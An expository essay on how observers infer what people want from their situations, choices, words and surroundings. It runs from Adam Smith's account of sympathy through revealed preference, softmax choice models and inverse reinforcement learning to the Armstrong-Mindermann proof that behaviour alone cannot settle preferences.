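# Inferring what people want from their situations, their behaviour and their reported feelings, and the role of the observer's own preferences

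## What counts as evidence of what a person wants?

People cannot observe another person's wants directly, so they infer them from what the person does and says, how the person looks, and the circumstances the person is in. Philosophers and psychologists call the general ability mindreading. *Mindreading*, a short introduction to the field by Emma Otterski, defines it as the ability to understand other people's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and moods. Several disciplines have turned part of this skill into a method. Economists infer wants from purchases, and survey researchers ask people what they want. Doctors and relatives have to guess when a patient cannot speak, and machine learning researchers write programs that estimate a person's goals from a record of the person's actions.

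### Preference, choice, feeling and welfare

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea higher, even when she is drinking coffee. A choice is the act of taking an option. A stated preference is what she says she wants or would choose, and a stated feeling is her report of how she feels, such as a rating of her happiness or distress. Her welfare is how well her life goes for her, which she may not be able to notice.

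These usually occur together, which is why people can use the one word "want" for all of them, but not always. Suppose a woman is training for a marathon through the winter. If a friend asked her at the fifth kilometre of a run how she felt on a scale from 0 to 10, she would say 2, because she is cold and miserable and her legs hurt. She still wants to train, and would turn down a lift home. On Friday she stays in bed, and that evening she says she wishes she had run.

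Her rating of 2 out of 10 and her wish to keep running are both honest. They do not contradict each other, because the rating describes one experience, while the preference compares a miserable run now with a warm morning and a bad race in April. An observer who mistook the rating for a preference would wrongly advise her to quit, and one who took her running as a sign of enjoyment would be just as wrong. Her preference for training over being unprepared also does not show that she likes training for its own sake. She might gladly take the same fitness without the cold mornings.

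Friday is harder to interpret, because the fact that she stayed in bed fits two accounts when taken alone. She may have preferred bed to running at six in the morning and changed her preference by the evening, or she may have preferred to run all along and failed to do it.

Her welfare is another separate matter, since she may be developing a stress fracture that she cannot yet feel. Philosophers also disagree about what welfare is. If it is getting what one prefers, the training is good for her more or less by definition. If it is feeling good, the winter's training is bad for her unless she feels good enough in April to make up for it.

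A person's situation consists of her options and their drawbacks, the information she has, and outside circumstances such as the weather, the date of the race or the lift home. Her state is her own temporary condition, such as being tired, thirsty or in pain. A change in either can change what she does without changing her long-run preferences.

Economists call a preference that an observer infers from someone's choices a revealed preference. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a critique of the practice of designing AI systems around human preferences, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write that the idea is attractive because it offers a way to derive what a person prefers directly from what they choose, and to put a number on how much they prefer it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave such numbers a mathematical basis in 1944, when they proved that if a person's ranking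 of outcomes obeys certain rules of consistency, it can be represented by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

The theorem starts from a ranking that obeys the rules, and people often do not behave as though they had one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to framing effects, where a different description of the same options changes the choice, and to the rules of thumb people use because working out the best option would take too long. They also doubt that a complete ranking always exists. Some values may not be comparable on one scale, and in their view people construct preferences from reasons and values instead of having them ready-made. If that is right, the runner may have had no settled ranking of bed and pavement until the alarm went off, and any ranking an observer infers from Friday morning would be partly a product of that morning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also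 warn that adding up the preferences people express may not track their welfare.

What a person says she wants may itself be a guess. Katja Grace (2016), in *How do we know our own desires?*, describes longing for something with little idea what it is. She considers a drink of water and checks whether that appeals, or opens Facebook in case she wants company, and so guesses at her desire from how her mind responds. Grace wonders whether people also guess, only better, when a desire seems obvious. People readily accept that someone can be wrong about which of two cookies she wants, since she may not know which tastes better, but they trust her when she says she wants something delicious. If Grace is right, they trust her too much, and people are wrong about their own desires fairly often. Her very short blog post relies on one person's introspection, so it establishes little about how often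 people are wrong. It does give a reason to treat "I want X" as evidence, perhaps very good evidence, rather than as a direct measurement of the desire.

### Mara and the two cafés

Mara leaves her office to get a coffee. There is a café close by. She walks past its door and carries on to another one, farther down the street. Someone watching from across the road wonders whether she prefers the farther café. The observer could use:

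1. The distances. The farther café costs Mara extra walking, and the size of that cost matters. If the two cafés stood side by side, the faintest liking could have tipped her. The longer the detour, the stronger the preference it would take to explain it, and a simple model can turn that thought into a calculation.
2. Her walk. This includes which door she went through, and also how she got there, for example whether she slowed down at the first café and looked in through the window.
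3. Her words. Asked about it, she might say that the farther place makes better coffee, or that she is meeting a friend there.
4. Her mood. She may come out smiling or scowling.
5. What the observer would have done. Somebody who would never pass one decent coffee to reach another will find the walk puzzling and look for a special reason. A regular at the farther café will see nothing to explain.

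None of these is enough alone to show what Mara wants. The scowl could be about the coffee or about a phone call. (Psychologists have run experiments on how much a face adds once the observer knows the situation.) The walk fits a preference for the farther café's coffee, but it also fits a wish for fresh air or to avoid a former boyfriend who works behind the nearer counter. In that last case Mara does prefer going to the farther café today, but an observer who concluded that she likes its coffee would be mistaken, because what she prefers depends on whether the options are described as cafés to visit or coffees to drink.

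Mara's beliefs matter too. If she wrongly thinks the near café closes on Mondays, her walk to the far one that day is no evidence of which coffee she likes, because she thought she had only one place to go. Otterski describes a standard psychological test of whether children can keep track of what someone else believes. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Children are asked where Sally will look when she comes back, and from the age of four or five they typically give the right answer, the basket. An observer who ignored Sally's false belief and tried to infer what she wanted from where she looked would have to conclude that she wanted an empty basket.

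An observer can also predict what Mara will do without attributing any want to her. Otterski gives the example of a hand moving towards a cup. One can predict that the person will pick up the cup by supposing that they want a drink, or by having noticed that people who reach towards cups usually pick them up. Similarly, an observer who has seen Mara pass the near café every day for a month can predict tomorrow's walk quite well without knowing why she takes it. Predicting someone's behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of understanding their preferences than it looks.

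### Adam Smith on sympathy

The fifth item on the list, what the observer would have done, seems the odd one out because it is a fact about the observer and not about Mara. Yet Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), one of the early treatments of the question, puts it at the centre. Smith begins from the premise that we have no immediate experience of what other people feel. Even when our brother is on the rack, we cannot sense what he suffers. Smith argues that we can form an idea of it only by imagining what we would feel in his place, and that the imagination can draw only on impressions of our own senses.

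Smith uses "sympathy" to mean fellow-feeling with any passion, including joy and gratitude as well as pity. His evidence is everyday observation. People who see a blow about to land on someone else's leg pull back their own, and a crowd watching a dancer on a slack rope twist and balance their bodies as he does. These examples make it plausible that observers often put themselves in the other person's place. But Smith opens with a much stronger claim, that this is the only way to form an idea of what someone feels, and the examples do not show that.

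Smith then considers a rival explanation, that feelings pass from one person to another just by being seen. He grants that this sometimes seems to happen, since a smiling face cheers people up. But the explanation fails for anger. Someone who comes across a man in a fury, and does not know what provoked him, feels no anger on his behalf, but can see the danger the man's enemies are in and so sides with them. The explanation fits grief only a little better. Before people know why someone is weeping, they feel curiosity and some unease, and they first ask, "What has befallen you?" Smith concludes, in the opening chapter of *Of the Sense of Propriety*, that sympathy arises less from the sight of the passion than from "that of the situation which excites it".

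Smith goes on to cases where the observer has a feeling that the other person does not have at all. We blush for a rude man who feels no shame himself. We pity someone who has lost his reason, although he may be laughing and singing. A mother who hears her sick infant moan adds to its discomfort her own terror of what may follow, which the infant cannot share because it has no idea of the future. We even feel sorry for the dead because they lie in the cold and the dark, and Smith traces this to our lodging "our own living souls in their inanimated bodies". In each case the observer's feeling comes from imagining being in the other person's situation.

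By Smith's own account, the method he thinks we all depend on goes wrong in a predictable way, because the observer brings along something the other person lacks. When someone has lost their reason, the spectator imagines being in that condition while still able to judge it with his present reason, which Smith adds is perhaps impossible. Smith also claims that the infant is not in anguish, though by his own premise he has no access to its feelings. He relies on a general belief that infants lack foresight, and uses it to correct what the imagination supplied. He offers no evidence for his further claim that the infant's present uneasiness "can never be great".

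Smith holds that people also use themselves to judge whether someone else's feelings are *appropriate*, by comparing those feelings with their own. If a man laments a misfortune more loudly than we think we would, we call him weak. Smith writes that the spectator's own sentiments are "the standards and measures" of the other person's. Estimating what somebody feels is different from approving of it, and an observer of Mara would do well to keep the two separate, because they are easy to confuse. An observer who cannot imagine walking that far for a coffee may decide that Mara is being silly, when her walk is evidence that she cares about coffee more than he does.

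Much later in the book, Smith seems to change his account of sympathy. In *Of Those Systems Which Deduce the Principle of Approbation from Self-Love* (Part VII, Section III, Chapter I), he argues against Thomas Hobbes and his followers, who traced moral approval back to self-interest. He also rejects the argument that sympathy is selfish because I feel for you only by thinking about myself. When I grieve with you over the death of your only son, he says, I consider what I would suffer if I were really you, not what I, with my own character and profession, would suffer if I had a son and he died: "I not only change circumstances with you, but I change persons and characters." He adds that a man can sympathise with a woman in childbirth, although he cannot conceive of suffering her pains in his own person.

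An observer can imagine himself in another person's situation while keeping his own character, or he can imagine having the other person's character as well. The two exercises can give opposite answers about Mara. An observer who hates walking and cannot tell one coffee from another would, in her place, go straight into the near café. To imagine being Mara, he would have to imagine having her palate, her feelings about exercise and her history with the man behind the counter.

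The observer wants the second exercise, but it requires the information he was trying to get. If he knows nothing about Mara's tastes, he can only use his own, and he ends up imagining himself in her shoes instead of imagining being her. Smith does not explain in this chapter how we come to know the other person's character, and his opening chapter makes this harder to explain, because there he says that imagination copies only our own impressions. The second exercise can still be useful. A friend who knows half a dozen things about Mara may need imagination to work out what she would want on a particular day, though the friend's advantage over a stranger comes from knowing those things.

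### Projection, and two questions about it

Projection means using one's own preferences, feelings or state as evidence of another person's. This definition doesn't imply that the observer is mistaken, although in conversation "you're projecting" is usually an accusation. The observer who thinks "I would want to get out of this rain, so she probably does too" is projecting, and is probably right. The mother in Smith's example is also projecting, and by Smith's account she is partly wrong.

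People tend to confuse two complaints about projection. One is that it makes an observer's predictions less accurate. This can be tested by collecting guesses about what people want, finding out what they chose or said, and checking whether observers who relied on their own preferences did worse than they would have otherwise. The answer will surely depend on how alike the people are and on what else the observer knew. Someone with ordinary tastes and no other information may do rather well by assuming that strangers share those tastes, but the assumption would be a poor one once Mara has explained about the former boyfriend.

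The other complaint assumes that observers could stop if they tried, and whether they could depends on how people understand one another. Otterski describes the two theories that have dominated the subject. According to theory-theory, people understand others by applying a general theory of how beliefs and desires lead to behaviour, much as they use a rough theory of physics to predict that an apple will fall. An observer who did this could in principle leave out his own tastes. According to simulation theory, which is close to Smith's view, people take the other person's perspective and run the mental processes they would use to act themselves, so they rely on their own minds to understand someone else's. Critics of theory-theory object that dealing with people does not usually feel like doing science. Critics of simulation theory reply that a simulator still needs some theory, because he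 needs concepts such as belief and desire and some grasp of how they connect. Many simulation theorists now accept a mixture of the two. Some philosophers go further and argue that no one could begin to interpret another person without assuming some likeness between them.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Projection might be a constant source of error that nobody can do without, in which case it makes sense to correct for it, as one would with a watch that always runs five minutes fast. Or observers might be able to do without projection but still find it worth using, because it takes little effort and is often right. With a month's record of which café each passer-by chose, an observer could predict the next choice without consulting his own tastes. If he has no such record, and Mara has already gone round the corner, he may have little to rely on except his own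 tastes.

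## How can preferences be inferred from behaviour in a situation?

### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer demand that relied on a shopper's choices and made no claims about what goes on in her mind. The observer needs to know what she bought and what else she could have bought with the same money. If she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, the observer infers that she prefers the one she bought.

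To infer a preference from a purchase, an observer needs to know the prices as well as what was bought. Suppose Mara's weekly order at a café is either basket A, four coffees and a bun, or basket B, one coffee and four buns. When coffee costs £2 and buns cost £1, A comes to £9 and B to £6. If she buys A, she has turned down a B that she could afford, so she reveals a preference for A. If the prices are swapped, A comes to £6 and B to £9. She may then buy A because she doesn't have £9 to spend, so the observer can't tell from her order which basket she prefers.

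Under Samuelson's consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who takes A when she could have had B must not take B on another occasion when she could have had A. Mara would break it if she bought basket A in the week when A cost more and basket B in the week when B cost more. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of choices, so that if her choices rank A above B and B above C, no choice may rank C above A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite list of purchases meets a slightly looser version of Houthakker's condition, the shopper could have been maximising the same utility function in every purchase.

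This doesn't show that she has any such function in her head. Breaking the axiom doesn't show that she is irrational either, because she may have stopped liking coffee between the two weeks. The axioms assume that her tastes stayed the same, and a list of purchases cannot show whether they did. The method also only ranks her options, without measuring how much she prefers one to another.

A bigger practical difficulty is that people's choices vary from day to day. Suppose Mara goes to the far café on four days out of five, and as far as the observer can tell, both cafés are open every day and nothing else differs. Strictly speaking, her choices contradict each other, and the theory has no way to weigh the four days against the one. Most observers would say that she probably prefers the far café and that something happened on the fifth day to change her choice.

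### Choices with some noise in them

Random-utility models make room for the fifth day by treating choice as a matter of probability. In the most common version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × utility), so that for two options

P(A) = exp(β × utility of A) / (exp(β × utility of A) + exp(β × utility of B))

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and β (beta) sets how closely choices follow utility. If β is 0, she takes each option half the time. If A is better by one unit, she takes it 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 5. Widening the gap between the options has the same effect as raising β. With β at 1, a gap of two units raises the 73% to 88%. So the rule predicts that people will often take the worse option when the difference is small, and seldom when it is large. Economists call this rule the multinomial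 logit, and machine learning researchers call it softmax.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes two different justifications for the same formula. Economists usually suppose that Mara always takes what she likes best at that moment, but that the observer can't see some of her reasons, such as a sudden craving or a forgotten umbrella. The formula follows exactly if these hidden influences have a Gumbel probability distribution. An early machine learning method instead treated the randomness as error, so that Mara went to the near café on the fifth day by mistake. Her choices can look exactly the same under both accounts, but someone advising her would want to know which is right, because the near café was the better choice for her that day only under the first.

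If Mara likes two cafés equally, the rule predicts that she will make half her visits to each. If the observer counts the far café's back door as a third option, the rule predicts that two thirds of her visits will be to the far café, even though her preferences haven't changed. Economists illustrate the same problem with a bus company that paints half its buses a different colour. The observer therefore has to decide what counts as a separate option before applying the rule. The rule also accounts only for random errors, though people make many systematic ones. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) acknowledges this limit in its own use of softmax.

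### Mara's walk, with numbers

An observer who has a model of how wants lead to choices can use Bayes' rule to reason backwards from a choice to a want. The observer starts with a probability for each explanation of the choice, works out how likely the choice would be under each one, and shifts belief towards the explanations that make it more likely.

Let d be how much more Mara values the far café's coffee than the near café's, ignoring the walk. Suppose that d is either 0 or 2 and that the observer thinks these equally likely. The extra walk lowers the far café's overall value to her by 1, and β is 1. If d is 2, the far café is better by 1 overall and she goes there with probability 0.73. If d is 0, it is worse by 1 and she goes there with probability 0.27. When the observer sees her go there, his probability that d is 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or 0.73.

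The table repeats the calculation for other situations. In every row Mara does the same thing, and goes to the far café.

| Mara's situation | Chance she goes there if d = 0 | Chance she goes there if d = 2 | Probability that d = 2, once she has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extra walk costs her 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| The extra walk costs her 3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Both cafés are equally far | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
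| She enjoys the extra walk, which is worth 1 to her | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| She believes the near café is closed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The last row is the earlier case in which Mara wrongly thinks the near café is closed, and the observer's probability stays at 0.50. Her walk is evidence of what she wants only to the extent that she would have acted differently if she had wanted something else. The same act therefore means different things in different situations, and an observer who doesn't know the situation can infer very little from the act.

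Making the walk longer strengthens the evidence only up to a point, and the observer's probability never rises above 0.88. If the detour is very long, her walk is very improbable under both explanations, and he can only divide his belief between them. A sensible observer would then suspect that d is larger than 2 or that she is avoiding somebody, but the calculation compares only the explanations he put in.

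The observer's own tastes can also affect his estimate of how much she minds the walk. If he hates walking and assumes that she does too, he will use the first row and be fairly confident about the coffee. If she enjoys walking, his probability should have been 0.57, which is close to not knowing.

Watching for longer helps if the noise on each day is independent. In the first row's situation, each further trip to the far café multiplies the odds in favour of d = 2 by about 2.7, and after three days the observer's probability that d = 2 is 0.95. But if a former boyfriend works at the near café every day, all three trips have the same cause, so the noise is not independent. Rawat and Rust list this kind of independence as a restrictive assumption that the standard economic models make to keep the computation manageable.

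### From single choices to plans

Most behaviour comes in sequences, and a person may not value a single step for its own sake. Mara turns left at the corner because of where it leads. To interpret the turn, the observer needs a model of how she plans.

Economists, machine learning researchers and cognitive scientists use much the same model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process. It specifies the circumstances a person can be in, the actions open to her in each, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next circumstance. A reward function specifies how much each step is worth to her, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what she can expect afterwards. If she uses these values to choose actions by the softmax rule, an observer can calculate the probability of any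 path, then look for the rewards that would make the path she took likely.

The economists' version is called dynamic discrete choice. In 1987, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's work on single choices to study how the maintenance manager at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin decided when to replace each bus's engine. A new engine costs money immediately, but an old one gets more expensive to maintain. Rust used records of mileage and replacements to estimate the costs that would make the manager's decisions sensible.

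Economists want such estimates mainly to predict what people would do in conditions not yet observed. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, so there is little record of how Danes behave when the tax is low. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Gillingham and others estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the high tax and then simulated other rates. The study found that lowering the car tax and raising the petrol tax would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. There is some evidence that such predictions can be accurate. Rawat and Rust cite a field experiment by Todd and Wolpin in which a model fitted only to the control group accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour.

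Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defining it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. That works for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as -1. But a reward function for scrambling an egg is hard to write down, and it may be easier to have the program watch someone who can scramble eggs.

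In a widely used version, which Brian Ziebart and others developed, the researcher first picks features that might matter. For a driver these could be distance, traffic and hills. The program starts with a weight for each feature, calculates how a driver with those weights would behave under the softmax rule, and totals the hills and traffic that driver would meet. It then compares these totals with those of the real drivers. If the real drivers met fewer hills, it lowers the weight on hills, and it repeats the process until the totals match. According to Rawat and Rust, a model of this family predicted nearly 80% of the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers in data that the researchers had held back from training. Google Maps has since applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips, and reported a 16–24% improvement in the quality of its suggested routes. These are good results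 for prediction, but they are weaker evidence that the weights reflect what drivers care about, because more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour.

Cognitive scientists use this mathematics to describe how ordinary people work out what others want. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from a principle of rationality: observers expect people to pursue their goals efficiently, given what they believe. To reason back from an action to a goal, the observer needs to know how likely the action would be if the person had that goal. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) suggests that he can estimate this by imagining the other person's planning. This resembles Adam Smith's account of sympathy, except that the observer imagines the other person's plans rather than her feelings.

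Baker and colleagues tested the idea with animated figures that moved through simple mazes towards possible goals. Their model gives the figure a penalty of 1 for each sideways or vertical step, the square root of 2 for a diagonal step, and 1 for standing still, so a rational figure heads for its goal without delay. People judged the figure's goal as it moved, judged in retrospect what its goal had been earlier, or predicted where it would go next. Baker and colleagues compared these judgments with several versions of the model. In some versions the figure could change its goal on the way, and in others it could have an errand to do before its final goal. They included both possibilities because real observers consider both. For example, a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs back may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand such as posting a letter. Baker and colleagues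 conclude that people's inferences about goals were approximately rational, at least with these simplified displays.

Julian Jara-Ettinger and others call a related account the naive utility calculus, in which people explain each other's actions as a trade-off between expected rewards and costs, both of which can differ from person to person. Liu and Spelke (2017) write that by the age of five, children attribute beliefs and desires to others by assuming that people plan for the greatest utility. Similar reasoning seems to start much earlier. *AGENT* (2021), a set of tests of psychological reasoning for machines, draws on an experiment in which infants saw a figure jump and land behind a screen. The infants expected the screen to fall and reveal an obstacle that made the jump necessary. They had inferred an unseen part of the situation from an apparently wasteful action. An adult does the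 same when he sees Mara walk past an open café and wonders what is wrong with it.

All of these methods must assume something about what the person believes. Economists commonly assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match what tends to happen. Rawat and Rust point out that machine learning methods that never model these beliefs explicitly still rely on the same assumption. Baker and colleagues assumed in their 2009 model that the figure could see the whole maze. Each assumption rules out the last row of the café table, where Mara is wrong about which café is open.

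An observer who already knows what someone wants can use their behaviour to estimate their beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study that did this with professional tennis players. It is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game, so a pattern of serves that doesn't maximise the chance of winning suggests a mistaken belief about which serves work. Inferring wants and beliefs together is harder. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) presents a method that assigns a probability to each combination of goal and beliefs, based on what the person did.

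### People who are mistaken or tempted

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who hold false beliefs and also fail to stick to their plans. One example is someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats departures from the best choice as random noise will infer that this person values smoking, because noise would not produce a cigarette every day. The model may still predict the smoking very well.

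Evans and colleagues represent temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply at first and more gently as the delay grows. In the simplest version, a reward that is d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow then values them at 100 and 55, so she takes the $100. If both offers are thirty days further off, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so she prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100. The marathon runner who meant to train on Friday but stayed in bed could have been discounting hyperbolically.

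The model also allows two kinds of planner. A Naive agent does not foresee that it will change its mind, whereas a Sophisticated agent does. Evans and colleagues illustrate them with a small street map that has a vegetarian café, two branches of a donut store and a noodle shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café, passes a donut store just before it, and goes in. If she had wanted a donut from the start, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer. Her route makes sense if she is Naive and likes the café more than donuts, but not enough to resist a donut at close range. Beth has the same tastes but is Sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donuts.

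The program considers many possible agents, each with its own tastes, beliefs, strength of discounting and amount of noise, and calculates how probable each one is given the path. Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same paths. In one experiment, 120 people had already seen the agent go to the vegetarian café twice, and knew that it had accurate information. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. In another experiment, people were not shown the earlier visits or told that the agent had accurate information, and they saw that the noodle shop on Beth's route was closed. They more often wrote that the agent had not known about the nearer donut store, had expected the noodle shop to be open, or just liked one donut store better. The program also ranked mistaken beliefs and plain preferences above temptation, since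 temptation explains these paths only if the agent's tastes fall within a narrow range. People and the program agreed on the three most likely explanations for each path, though only 31 people judged Alice's path and 40 judged Beth's.

In the last experiment, the agent went to the donut store twice and once took Beth's long way round to the vegetarian café. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without temptation inferred that it preferred donuts and treated the trip to the café as noise. Of 50 people, 54% said that the agent preferred the café. This is weak support for the model, though Evans and colleagues take it as agreement. Their margin of error of 7 points either way already includes an even split, and the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives a margin of about 14. The share of people who hold an opinion also does not measure the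 same thing as the program's confidence in it. The result does count against the simple rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often, because by that rule nearly everyone should have said donuts.

These experiments can only compare the program's inferences with those of human judges, because a figure on a map has no real preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard. Without one, if someone chooses donuts two times out of three, a human judge and the program might both attribute the choice to temptation when the person simply likes donuts.

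### Evidence in how people arrange their surroundings

An observer who arrives after someone has acted may still be able to infer what that person wanted from the results. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. A visitor does not need to be told not to knock it over, because someone must have built it and would probably not have made the effort without caring about it.

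Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. A robot enters a room where Alice has been living. For various preferences she might have, it simulates what she would have done in the past and estimates how likely she would have been to leave the room as it is now. An unbroken vase stands in the middle of the floor. If Alice did not mind breaking vases, she would quite probably have walked through that spot by now, so the intact vase is evidence that she does mind. The robot learns much less about whether she minds walking on the carpet, because the carpet would look the same either way.

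Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated worlds and compared it with two programs that avoid side effects by penalising changes to the surroundings. All three avoided breaking the vase on the way to a door. In another world, there were apple trees and a basket with two apples in it, and the robot had no instructions. The new algorithm inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and kept picking them, while the other two programs picked none. In a third world, a toy train needed a fresh battery to keep running, and one of Alice's two batteries was gone. The robot had been told only to go to a door. The new algorithm fetched the remaining battery, while the other two programs let the train stop. But the new algorithm inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and, wrongly, that she disliked having batteries around, because either preference would explain the missing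 battery.

The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot inferred that she was roughly indifferent, and broke it. The inference was reasonable on the evidence, for the same reason that we learn nothing from Mara's walk if she thinks the near café is closed. But the robot acted as though weak evidence that Alice cared were evidence that she didn't. When Shah and colleagues left the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she could have broken the vase.

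Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic. They gave the robot a list of the features that might matter and full knowledge of how its world works. Without that knowledge, it could not tell apples that somebody picked from apples that fell into the basket. Alice also lives alone in these worlds, whereas most people share their surroundings. A visitor who sees an expensive coffee grinder in Mara's flat might think it explains why she walks to the far café, but the grinder could be her flatmate's.

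## Why can behaviour alone not settle what someone wants?

Every method in the previous section starts from a rule that connects wants to behaviour. Samuelson assumes that his shopper never contradicts herself, the softmax rule treats Mara's mistakes as random, and the program that interpreted Alice's walk into the donut store was given a description of temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without such a rule, an observer cannot uniquely determine both what a person wants and how well she pursues it from her behaviour alone, however much of it he sees.

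### Three explanations of one walk

One model describes a person by her policy, reward function and planner. Her policy, π, is the complete list of what she would do in every situation she could be in. Her reward function, R, scores each action in each situation from -1 to 1. Her planner, p, is the rule that turns the reward function into the policy, so p(R) = π, and it contains all her skill and all her mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if they produce her policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to choose among the compatible pairs.

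Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows how the world works and knows the person's whole policy. In Mara's case, this includes what she would do in situations that never come up. He can predict her perfectly, so watching her for another year would teach him nothing. But he still has at least three possible explanations of why she walks to the far café.

| Her reward function | Her planner | What a helpful observer would do |
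|---|---|---|
| She values the far café more | She does what brings her the most reward | Offer her a lift to the far café |
| She values the near café more | She does what brings her the least reward | Steer her into the near café |
| She values both equally | She walks to the far café by a fixed rule, whatever she values | Nothing, because neither café is better for her |

The second explanation sounds mad, but a single act can also have two plausible explanations that involve opposite wants. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and he can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be going by the probabilities, so she expects to win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win big, and be judging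 by his confidence, so she expects to lose. An observer could learn more by watching a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she would then act on what she wants, and that assumption is false in the second row of the table.

### Any want fits any behaviour

The first result is a "no free lunch" theorem, meaning a proof that no method can succeed without assumptions. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. Mara's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. For example, she might want above all for the far café to go bankrupt, but have a planner that sends her there to buy coffee.

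Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. If Mara's rewards all doubled, her best choices and her ranking of the options would stay the same, so it wouldn't matter that the observer couldn't detect the change. Other ambiguities disappear if she always acts optimally and he watches her in enough different situations. If he doesn't know how competent she is, watching her in more situations may not help.

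Armstrong and Mindermann also show how much this ignorance could harm someone the observer tries to help. Regret is the difference between the best result she could have had and the result she gets. They use a theorem by Tom Everitt and others to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose a robot fetches Mara's coffee from one of two cafés, and she gets 1 if it goes to the café she wants and -1 if it goes to the other. If the robot always goes to the far café and she wanted the near one, her regret is 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, she gets 0 on average and her average regret is 1, whichever café she wanted. Without some assumption about her planner, the robot can't guarantee her a better average than the coin toss gives.

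### Why the simplest explanation does not help

An obvious response is that two of the explanations in the table are contrived, and that a sensible observer prefers simple explanations, a preference known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. A string of a million sevens is simple by this measure because a very short program can print it.

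Their second result is that contrived pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Running a planner on a reward function is a simple operation, and it has to produce Mara's whole policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. And a programmer who has that program can turn it into a pair with very little extra code. There are three easy ways to do it:

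1. Write a planner that follows the policy regardless, and set the reward to 0 everywhere.
2. Give a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy prescribes and 0 to every other action, and write a planner that takes the action with the largest immediate reward.
3. Reverse both signs in the previous pair, so that the prescribed action earns -1 and the planner takes the action with the smallest reward.

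Suppose the shortest program for Mara's policy is a million bits long and each conversion adds a hundred bits. All three pairs are then very close to the shortest possible length. Such pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, explain nothing about Mara. In the second, for example, she just wants to do whatever she does.

The sign reversal works on every compatible pair, including the one a sensible friend of Mara's would accept. If Mara loves good coffee and pursues it with ordinary human clumsiness, a woman who hated good coffee and pursued the opposite of what she wanted, just as clumsily, would behave identically. The two descriptions are about equally long, so the observer can't use simplicity to decide which is true.

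Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that degenerate pairs are still among the simplest when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Penalising complexity in only the planner or only the reward function fails because degenerate pairs can put nearly all their complexity in the other half. Requiring the two halves to be equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but it would still allow a pair in which Mara follows a fixed rule on weekdays and wants to do whatever she does at weekends. The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, because anyone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character.

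Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones because it contains information that behaviour does not. It implies how far the person falls short of what she wants in every situation. They cite an experiment on anchoring, the effect of an irrelevant number on a judgment, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A record of what each person would pay does not show how much of the price came from taste and how much from the number. The observer therefore has to get this information from somewhere else. Degenerate pairs avoid the problem by implying that the person never makes a mistake, or that she always makes the worst one available.

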